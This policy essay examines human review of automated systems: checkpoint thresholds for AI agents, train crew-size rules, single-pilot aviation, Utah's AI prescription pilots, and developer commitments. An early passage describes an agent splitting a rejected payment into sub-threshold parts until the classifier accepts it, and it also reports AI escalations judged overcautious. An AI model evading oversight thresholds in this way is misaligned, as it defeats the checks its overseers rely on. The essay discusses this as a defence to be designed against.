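A selective checkpoint fails if the software puts a dangerous action in the wrong category. With the earlier numbers, failing to review one $20,000 action costs as much, on average, as about 70 unnecessary reviews of $50 actions. Firms should therefore send doubtful cases to a person, but not so many that the reviewer tires. Suppose a firm has 100 of these $20,000 actions and its software fails to flag 10. Sending those 10 to the clerk as well would save about $1,200 on average. But if the extra false alarms tired her and cut her catch rate from 60% to 50%, expected losses across the 100 actions would rise by $2,000.

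Splitting an action into smaller ones is a problem for any threshold. If a $20,000 payment is divided into 61 equal parts, each part falls below the $333 break-even point. An agent might do this without trying to evade oversight, by retrying a rejected payment in smaller amounts. Explaining a block to the agent, as Cursor does, could make this more likely if the agent finds a version of the same action that the classifier accepts. A daily limit on total payments to each recipient, counted across all of the firm's agents, would catch most split payments. Private information that an agent reveals a little at a time is much harder to total.

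Agents can also repeat one mistake many times. Suppose the property manager's agent gives 400 tenants a $50 credit for a heating failure that affected only one building. If there is a 1% chance that the agent misread the instruction and got the whole batch wrong, one $2 check of the batch is worth $120, even though checking any single credit appears to be worth $0.30. Checkpoints should therefore group actions that depend on the same decision.

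The hardest objection to answer is that the people who classify actions often gain from a low-risk label. In Kang's central scenario, agents are assumed to write code at 55% of their unsupervised speed under the strictest oversight and at 98% under the lightest. If those figures are right, a team could work nearly 80% faster by getting its task relabeled so that it moves from the strictest oversight to the lightest. A firm may even be able to justify a low-risk label honestly if it bears little of the potential loss. If it bears 1% of a $20,000 loss, the action puts only $200 of its own money at risk, which is below the break-even point.

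An inspector can check a firm's risk labels by drawing 200 actions at random from those labeled low-risk and rating them again, with losses to outsiders included. If none turns out to be high-risk, high-risk actions probably make up less than 1.5% of all those labeled low-risk. That might still be too many for an agent that takes a million actions a year. For the few kinds of action that can do great harm to outsiders, it would be safer for a regulator to list which ones need review, as the Bank of Thailand did, and to set amounts below which a firm can skip it.

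## Minimum crew rules for trains and airliners

Even when a regulator lists the actions that need review, an inspector has to find out whether anyone really reviewed them. A minimum crew rule is much easier to check because the inspector only has to count the people on the train or in the cockpit, which also makes violations easier to punish. In the two-firm game, fines deterred cheating only if inspectors detected enough violations, and they are far more likely to do so when a crew member is missing than when a reviewer approves an action carelessly.

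Two people can sit in a cab without either of them paying attention, so transport regulators use other rules to govern the quality of the crew's work. American railroads, for example, must use qualified engineers and conductors and test employees at random for drugs and alcohol. If a crew minimum were the only rule, a railroad could save money by filling the second seat with someone untrained.

### From five crew members to two

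The American crew rule took more than a decade to write. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted its history in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the 2–1 ruling that upheld the rule on 11 August. Trains had around five crew members in the 1960s but two by the 1990s, as technology took over some of the work. The engineer drives the train. The conductor leads the crew, manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual problems such as mechanical faults. No federal regulation set a minimum crew, and in recent years more railroads have begun to run trains with one person.

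In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its tank cars of crude oil exploded and burned, killing 47 people and forcing 2,000 to evacuate. The next month the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affects safety, but the committee's working group could not agree. In 2016 the FRA proposed a two-person minimum with exceptions. It admitted it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones.

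Lac-Mégantic is weaker evidence for a crew minimum than it appears. Canadian investigators could not conclude that having a one-person crew contributed to the accident, and the FRA later attributed the accident to the crew member's failure to follow rules. A second crew member might have noticed the violation or gone along with it. The FRA also cited a collision at Casselton, North Dakota, where crew members kept an oil fire from getting out of control. The two trains had crews of two and three, so the case suggests that extra people help after a crash but doesn't show that they prevent one.

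In 2019 the FRA withdrew its proposal because its data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws that set a minimum crew size. In *FRA just reduced the prospects of a safer railroad industry*, the rail union SMART-TD objected that the agency had selected its facts to play down both accidents. In 2021 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the withdrawal, reasoning that the FRA could not use a lack of data to justify what amounted to a nationwide one-person rule. The FRA started again in 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favor of a rule, and issued the final rule in April 2024.

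### When one person may run a train

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires two crew members by default, with exceptions for operations that don't pose significant safety risks. The requirements depend on the railroad's size and whether it carries hazardous materials. Class I railroads are the largest, Class II railroads are regional, and the approximately 600 Class III railroads are short lines.

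| One-person operation | Route | What the railroad must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class II or III, already running for two years before the rule took effect | Notice | Notify the FRA, adopt safety rules, fit an alerter |
| Class II or III, new, without hazardous materials | Notice | The same |
| Class I, or any railroad starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Special approval | Also submit a risk assessment and wait for approval |

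Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, existing one-person train operations had until September 2024 to file a notice and until June 2026 to fit alerters. An alerter sounds an alarm if the engineer stops responding, and eventually brakes the train.

A railroad that wants special approval must identify the hazards of removing the second person, calculate the risk from each, and provide evidence that its safeguards make the operation "as safe or safer" than a two-person one. The FRA publishes the petition, accepts comments for 60 days, and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. Railroads that win approval must report safety data every year. Railroads that use the notice route must also adopt operating rules that keep the train as safe as a two-person crew would, but they don't have to convince the FRA of this before they start.

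Even a rule that sets the number of crew members can be ambiguous. As far as the Eleventh Circuit majority could tell, the rule requires two people on the train but does not require both to be in the controlling cab. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, and a conductor at the far end cannot notice that the engineer has misread a signal.

### The judges' disagreement over safety and wages

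The judges had to decide only whether the FRA had acted reasonably and explained its decision, not whether two people are safer than one. The majority thought it had. Trains were getting longer, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. FRA-sponsored research had raised concerns about the mental demands on a lone crew member. Positive Train Control, a system designed to prevent collisions and speeding, was still new and sometimes failed. The FRA also listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system doesn't perform.

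The majority also gave weight to firsthand accounts. A former engineer described a young child on the track who did not react to the train's horn and bell. He said his conductor saved the child by running out onto the nose of the engine as a visual warning.

The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, objected that the FRA had found largely the same evidence insufficient in 2019. The study the FRA cited on train length covered 2008 to 2017, and its report on new technology dated from 2009. None of the research linked crew size to accidents, and the agency identified no accident that it attributed to having one person on board instead of two.

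Branch's criticism of the accident figures seems right. All the main-line trains of the largest railroads have at least two crew members, so much of the increase in human error presumably happened on trains that already met the new standard. The increase therefore doesn't show that a second person prevents such errors, though it is a reason to worry about rail safety. The majority replied that major accidents are rare and can be catastrophic, so statistical certainty would require waiting for enough one-person trains to crash. It added that the railroads had no evidence that crew size makes no difference.

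The judges also disagreed about wages, the cost that gives railroads a reason to cut crews. The FRA's estimate of the rule's cost, $6.6 million over ten years, left out the wages of second crew members. The agency reasoned that railroads already using two people would pay nothing extra, and that others could avoid the cost by qualifying for an exception. The majority accepted this because the statute did not require a cost-benefit analysis and the railroads had not shown that the FRA would reject their petitions. Branch answered that because the FRA had chosen to do such an analysis, it could not leave out an obvious cost. Even a railroad that wins approval has to pay the second person while it waits, and the FRA had acknowledged in court that it expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

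Branch has the better economic argument, whatever the law requires. If railroads would have kept two-person crews anyway, the rule costs them little but also prevents few accidents. If the rule stops them from cutting crews, its cost includes the wages they would have saved. The FRA claimed the benefits of preventing crew cuts but left those wages out of the costs.

The litigation may continue. Curley (2026) reported in September that railroad groups had asked the full court to rehear the case. The groups argued that the ruling expands agencies' authority and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent.

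### Two petitions for one-person crews

Two short lines, First Coast Railroad and Georgia Central Railway, have asked the FRA for special approval to run trains with one-person crews. According to SMART-TD's *Serious concerns raised as two short lines petition for one person train*, both would move the conductor from the locomotive to a road vehicle that follows the train. The union complains that the petitions don't make clear what counts as "close proximity". A conductor in a car could still help clear a blocked crossing, but couldn't pull the emergency brake if the engineer collapsed. An alerter would eventually stop the train, so the risk depends largely on how quickly it reacts.

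The Federal Railroad Administration's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026) set a 14 May deadline for comments on First Coast's request. That day the Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of unions, objected to Georgia Central's petition, and it also opposed First Coast's. Georgia Central's letter is dated 7 November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia Trains Seek Solo Operator Approval from Feds*, so the usual 120 days had probably passed before the comments arrived.

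It is unclear whether the FRA has since decided either petition. Under the regulation, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a petition not decided within 120 days stays pending. The railroad may not start the proposed operation until the FRA approves it, so the FRA can keep a second person on the train by leaving the petition undecided.

### One pilot in the cockpit

European rules require at least two pilots on large commercial airplanes. In a study concluded in June 2025, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, examined two ways of using fewer. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, which might follow later, one pilot would fly the whole trip. Both would rely on help from the ground and a cockpit that reduces the pilot's workload, and both must be at least as safe as flying with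 two pilots.

The project used surveys, workshops, consultations with manufacturers and simulator experiments, and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that the cruise-only version is as safe as flying with two pilots. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off with nobody there to notice. The resting pilot could take over, but people are often slow and confused just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's actions, and nobody could take the controls while she used the toilet.

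EASA has ruled out flying with one pilot during the cruise for now because the concept had to match today's level of safety and there was no proof that it did. EASA did not show that it is more dangerous. It wants airlines to gain experience with new cockpit technology, such as systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, on flights that still have two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if that technology proves beneficial.

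### Who has to prove what

Much of the FRA's evidence stayed the same between 2019 and 2024, but the burden of proof shifted. In 2019 the FRA wanted evidence that one-person crews were less safe before it would require two people. Under the 2024 rule, a large railroad has to provide evidence that one-person crews are at least as safe before it can use them. When there is too little data to show either, the side with the burden of proof loses.

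Accident records can rarely settle whether one-person trains are as safe as two-person trains. Suppose two-person trains have one serious accident per million trips, and a short line runs ten one-person trains a day. To show with 95% confidence that its accident rate is no higher, the line would need to run about three million trips without an accident, which would take more than 800 years. If its trains are exactly as safe as two-person trains, it would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. If they are ten times safer, it would have about a 74% chance.

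A regulator required to prove that one-person trains are more dangerous would have just as much difficulty. Even if their accident rate were twice as high, this railroad would have a serious accident only once every 137 years.

A second crew member can be worth employing even if her effect on safety is too small to detect. If she costs $400 a trip and a serious accident costs $1 billion, she pays for herself by preventing 0.4 accidents per million trips, for example by reducing the rate from 1.4 to 1. Researchers would need well over 100 million trips with each crew size to detect that difference reliably.

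Regulators therefore have to use indirect evidence. The FRA's risk assessment divides the problem into hazards that a railroad can address one at a time, for example by fitting an alerter in case the engineer collapses. But this covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of, and few risk assessments would have included a child who ignores a train's horn.

The burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse and how easily someone could correct it. Keeping an unnecessary conductor costs $400 a trip until the regulator drops the requirement, while removing a necessary one might do no harm for decades and then lead to an accident that destroys the center of a town. This is a good reason to make railroads prove that the conductor is unnecessary before one person runs an oil train, but a much weaker reason to require the same of a short line that carries gravel, which only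 has to notify the FRA.

However, a safety test that nobody can pass amounts to a ban. The railroads told the court that the "as safe or safer" test is "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". If so, one-person operations could never produce the evidence needed to approve them. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rule avoids part of this problem by letting smaller railroads run one-person trains, whose records the agency can study. The agency can also approve trials, as it did in its *Program Approval* for self-propelled battery-electric vehicles at Georgia Central. Better accident reports would help too. In 2016 federal accident investigators recommended that the FRA record how many people were in the controlling cab, because its form recorded only how many were on the train.

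### Safety or jobs

Critics see the crew rule as a way of protecting jobs. The National Taxpayers Union, whose foundation filed a brief supporting the railroads, argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that the FRA acted "under the guise of safety" after Congress had refused to set a minimum. According to Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*, the rule followed a union fight to preserve staffing, when a 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, had increased scrutiny of rail safety. The choice of two people also fits this explanation, because some of the FRA's arguments for a second crew member would support a third, but it chose the number that most railroads already employed.

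Supporters reply that the second person does real safety work. The engineers' union, BLET, calls the ruling a victory for safety and credits the Trump administration with defending a rule that the FRA had issued under President Biden. The railroads also have a financial interest, since smaller crews would save them wages. A rule meant only to protect jobs would not need exceptions for small railroads, although those exceptions don't cover the largest railroads, where the most jobs are presumably at stake.

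A rule that unions wanted in order to protect jobs could still prevent accidents, so the motives behind it don't show whether it works. The FRA's decisions on petitions for one-person crews will be more informative. If the agency approves petitions with convincing safeguards, it is treating the rule as a safety standard. If it rejects every petition or leaves them all pending, the critics are probably right.

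### Crew minimums for software agents

A minimum staffing rule for agents needs a unit to count. Trains are easy to count, and a conductor can't be on two at once. But a firm can merge ten agents into one without changing the work they do, so a rule requiring one supervisor for every ten agents would be easy to evade. Staff time per action would be a better measure. A regulator might require the kitchen distributor to schedule an hour of review for every 20 payments, or 20 hours a week for its 400 invoices. An inspector could compare the payroll with the payment log, though she couldn't tell whether the clerk was reading the invoices.

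The evidence about train crews doesn't transfer well to AI agents, because a conductor not only watches the engineer but also applies hand brakes, tracks down faults and tells firefighters what the train is carrying. A person who only monitors an agent has less to keep her alert, so requiring a second person would probably add less safety. The research on pilots may be more relevant to firms that leave agents running at night. A technician who wakes at 3 a.m. to stop a faulty agent also has to deal with sleep inertia, and she may not know what the agent has been doing.

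The FRA's combination of a default, a notice route and special approval could work for agents. The distributor might only have to notify a regulator before letting an agent file emails without review, but need approval before letting it make large payments. Like an alerter, a cap on daily payments could limit the damage when nobody responds. But a regulator could not read a petition from every business that uses an agent. It would probably have to assess each provider's product and set conditions for deployers.

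Regulators would also have to decide whether an unreviewed agent must be as safe as human staff or as safe as a reviewed agent. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, the unreviewed agent would meet only the first standard, because it made fewer errors than staff but let more through than the reviewed agent. Rail and aviation regulators have an obvious baseline because two-person crews are already the norm.

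Agents do have the advantage of producing data faster than trains. The distributor's agent makes 3,000 payments in under eight weeks. If an audit finds all of them correct, the agent's error rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that it makes fewer than one disastrous payment in a million would take the distributor about 144 years, but a provider could do it in eight weeks by pooling records from 1,000 similar customers. But an update to the underlying model could make those records a poor predictor of the agent's later behavior.

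Deployers could also follow EASA's approach and test new safeguards before removing the reviewer. The distributor might install software that detects duplicate invoices, keep its clerk, and count the duplicates she catches that the software misses. If she finds none for several months, the owner could plant a few that the software can't detect to check that she is still looking.

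## Clinician review of medical AI

American law lets some medical software reach the market without government review if a clinician can check its recommendations. Utah is testing an approach in which doctors at first check every decision an AI system makes, then check fewer as evidence builds up. California and Illinois reserve certain decisions for clinicians, however good the software becomes.

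### The FDA's independent-review criterion

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and can require evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
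2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives or supports recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a particular patient.

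A program that advises a doctor to change a patient's blood pressure drug could qualify for the exemption if it shows the doctor the kidney test and the guideline behind the advice. It would fail the fourth criterion if it showed only the name of the new drug, and the third if it sent the advice straight to the patient. A program that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, however well it explains its findings.

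The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency also moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, which concerns whether the clinician can really review the advice. A tool for emergencies will still generally count as a device, because the clinician has no time to check its advice.

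The fourth criterion is better than simply requiring a clinician's approval, because it rewards developers for showing clinicians the information they need. But it depends on what the developer intends and makes possible, not on what the clinician does. If one company's program changes doses automatically and another's sends the same changes to a doctor with an explanation and an "approve" button, only the second can claim the exemption. The hospital then decides how much time the doctor has for each case. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a clinician formally in charge even if she rarely changes anything.

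### Doctronic's three phases

In Utah, the telehealth company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions. The state suspended some licensing rules to allow this, under a program for testing AI products. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes the system as autonomous, but also quotes a state senator who says it supports human judgment instead of replacing it. The senator's description fits the early part of the pilot better than the later part.

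A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title. It sets three phases:

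1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances past the first phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. The signed agreement had set the threshold at 250 patients in total, before the state changed the rule. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) also gave the threshold as 250 patients in total, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

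The change makes the test much stricter. The original threshold, spread over about 190 drugs, averaged little more than one patient per drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every drug has advanced. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with a true serious-error rate of about 1.2%.

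In the second phase, patients can start taking a drug before a doctor has looked at the request. A doctor who finds a mistake the next day can cancel most of a 90-day supply, but can't undo a dangerous drug interaction that has already happened. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in this phase, which contradicts the signed agreement.

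A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, including those no doctor has seen. The state's FAQ presents this as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each order. Patients can sue, but the agreement protects Doctronic's clinicians from professional discipline for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as they don't deal directly with the patient or another provider.

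Doctronic also has a financial reason to want less review. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a doctor costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review uses up the whole fee. A competitor allowed to skip the review could charge less or keep the savings.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, doctors would question about 65 recommended renewals and consider about 87 escalations unnecessary.

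Doctronic's own doctors made all of these assessments, using information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the doctor could agree with a dangerous renewal because both lacked the same information. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

The state also reports that in 97% of recommended renewals, either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. This figure is too high because the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so her reviews could only raise it. If she had also reviewed the approved cases and independently questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the renewals.

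The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so some disagreement with the AI probably reflects ordinary differences in medical judgment. But doctors who read the same incomplete file can agree with each other and all be wrong.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the prescription database leaves out, including lab results, blood pressure readings and recent diagnoses. For example, a patient who takes an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since her last prescription, which could make the drug unsafe for her. The memo recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their medical records or book a free appointment, but let them refuse. A strict requirement would shut out some of the people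 the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The same memo contains the best argument for the pilot. A doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, although the memo acknowledges that precise national data are scarce. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects might well be safer. But if ordinary refills get only nominal review, matching current practice is a low standard, and Doctronic's later phases could make it permanent.

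About three months after launch, the office said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Because a doctor was approving every request, the lack of reports is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

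Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can use the overcautious cases to tune the system to approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed the overcaution and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. That seems wise, because tuning the system to its reviewers' judgments would make it less safe if the reviewers were too quick to approve. The FAQ claims that companies gain nothing by escalating less, but the company has to pay for the doctor's time that each escalation takes.

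### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess patients at every refill, because patients might otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said at a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", as reported in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

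The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two officials said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They promised not to begin the second phase until the first had proved consistently safe, and invited the board to examine the data.

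The reply answers the case for an emergency suspension, since the pilot had not yet removed any doctor's review, but not the board's main objection that later phases would. The board also overstates its case, because many patients don't get the reassessment it describes from human doctors. Its members may have a professional interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but they also improved the pilot. The experts who vetted the pilot's drug list before launch had left on flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and Utah removed it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs.

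Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticized the pilot in a March commentary. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she objected that there was little evidence of how the system performed before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation, and that it was unclear who would answer for errors because Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability. She also warned that patients might lose the checkups that doctors schedule when prescriptions run out. The criticism about evidence was fair. Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs.

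Utah has since acted on some of these points by publishing results, beginning the independent evaluation, and proposing to delete the clause in which Doctronic denied liability for malpractice. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its advisory group. Her warning about "scope creep", as TechTarget reports it, still applies. She worries that once officials accept a system, its vendor can change it substantially with much less scrutiny.

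### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, for refills, pelvic floor exercise plans and acne prescriptions. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla Health, a different company from Doctronic, may prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild to moderate acne, including patients who have never used them. Nolla's app scores the acne from five photographs of the face and chooses a treatment from a restricted list.

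In the first phase, two doctors review each prescription before it goes out. In the second, they review every case afterwards, and in the third, at least 10% of cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one reviewing doctor and puts the first phase at 100 patients and the second at 500. Starting a treatment normally calls for more judgment than renewing one, but a mistake with acne cream is usually easier to reverse than one with a blood thinner, which Doctronic may renew.

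To advance, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with the reviewing doctors and miss no "hard stops", cases in which the system must not prescribe, such as pregnancy. The second condition is a weak test when few patients should trigger a hard stop. If 10 of 100 patients should, a system that misses one in five such patients still has an 11% chance of catching all 10.

The 95% target also creates a conflict of interest, because each time a reviewer disagrees with the AI, she makes it harder for the company to reach the phase in which it needs fewer reviewers. One of the doctors overseeing the pilot is Nolla's chief medical advisor. Utah says outside auditors will examine the decision records, which should help if they also look at cases where the doctor and the AI agreed.

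Neither company's system fits the FDA exemption well, because Nolla's analyzes images and Doctronic's deals directly with patients. That doesn't settle whether either is a medical device. When Doctronic launched, the FDA declined to comment on it, saying the matter was outside its purview. In KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Doctronic's executives described their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

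### Decisions reserved for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, after considering the patient's own records and circumstances. Insurers may still use software to approve treatment automatically.

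A doctor's signature does not guarantee a meaningful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, but an inspector who found 1.2-second decisions would have good reason to doubt that the doctor had considered the patient's circumstances.

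Illinois went further in 2025 by barring AI from conducting therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts before using the plan. Nevada passed similar limits the same year. Utah instead regulates mental health chatbots through disclosure and privacy rules. It has also authorized a company called Legion Health to renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says this pilot excludes controlled substances and that its human review follows the same phases as Doctronic's.

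A ban on AI therapy is easier to enforce than a duty to review carefully, because an inspector can open the app and see whether it offers treatment. Enforcement is harder when similar conversations are sold as coaching or companionship. A ban also has no built-in process for revision in light of new evidence. If an AI therapist proved safer than months on a waiting list, the Illinois legislature would have to change the law. Utah could extend a pilot, though that flexibility helps only if its pilots measure the right things.

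### Trials of doctors working with AI

Doctors sometimes fail to benefit from good AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors evidently ignored or misused correct suggestions, so requiring their approval could have made the diagnoses worse. However, the researchers wrote the model's prompts carefully, and the cases already included the relevant facts, which doctors have to gather themselves when they see real patients.

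Doctors also accept bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to about 45% even among very experienced ones. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues found a similar weakness among doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only sound ones.

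The best-known study of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI to highlight suspicious growths. It compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which they found at least one growth that may become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

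The fall is large enough to worry about, but the study did not assign patients at random. With AI, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original rate. Either the AI was not making up for the lost skill, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The centers were performing many more colonoscopies by then, and a hurried doctor might miss more growths with or without AI. The study is good evidence that hospitals should measure unaided performance, though it is weaker evidence that AI caused the decline.

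A newer Swedish trial, MASAI, gives more encouraging results for selective review. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with the help of AI. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, which cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group had cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which the screening may have missed. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that removing the second reader from low-risk scans did harm. Every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial does not show that radiologists are unnecessary.

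### What agreement between doctor and AI can show

Utah's pilots rely heavily on how often doctors agree with the AI, but a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same agreement rate. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals and 20 of them are mistakes. A careful doctor might question 90 renewals, including 16 of the mistakes, while a careless doctor who questions 90 at random would catch about two. Both would agree with the AI 91% of the time.

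To measure deference, Doctronic could ask doctors to use patients' full medical records to judge a random sample of requests before seeing the AI's recommendations. If the doctors still agreed with the AI in about 91% of cases, deference would not explain the original result. If agreement fell to 75%, much of the original agreement probably came from trusting the AI or from sharing its limited information. The company could also test doctors with planted errors, such as a new drug that interacts badly with the old one.

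A doctor and an AI can independently agree and both be wrong, so the state also needs to know what happened to the patients. It could randomly assign some prescription renewals to review before issue and others to review afterwards, then compare hospital visits and missed doses, much as the MASAI trial compared later cancers. Review before issue would be unnecessary if patients did equally well without it and the doctors who caught the planted errors found almost no other serious ones.

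Checking 10,000 renewals at $4 a review costs $40,000. That is clearly worthwhile if it prevents ten hospital stays costing $15,000 each, but not on financial grounds alone if it prevents only one. A first phase with 250 patients, or even 2,250 prescriptions, is too small to distinguish these cases. Utah would have to track patients' health through the later phases and be willing to bring the doctors back if their reviews prove worthwhile.

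## Voluntary commitments and agreements between AI developers

Utah can make Doctronic bring its doctors back because the company needs the state's permission to renew prescriptions. Developers of the most capable AI models, however, mostly decide for themselves how closely to supervise their agents. In 2026, several of them made public promises about this supervision, and Anthropic withdrew an earlier one.

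### Three kinds of commitment

A developer can promise to maintain its oversight whatever its rivals do, or only as long as they maintain theirs, or it can sign an enforceable agreement. In the two-firm game, each firm earns 10 a month if both keep their checkpoints and 8 if both drop them. If only one firm drops them, it earns 13 and the other earns 6.

If firm A unilaterally pledges to keep its checkpoints, only A's incentives change. B still earns more by dropping its own checkpoints, but A now loses reputation if it breaks its word. A will keep the pledge if that loss is worth more than 3 a month, or more than 2 if B has already dropped its checkpoints. Clients and employees can't punish A for breaking the pledge unless they can see what it does. A also needs to see what B does, unless it is willing to earn 6 indefinitely.

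If A instead promises to keep its checkpoints only while B does, the promise deters B only if A quickly notices when B drops them. Over a year, B earns 120 by keeping its checkpoints. If B drops them at the start, it earns 116 if A responds after four months, but 121 if A takes five, which is too late to deter B. B has to make the same promise in return, or A will be tempted to drop its checkpoints first.

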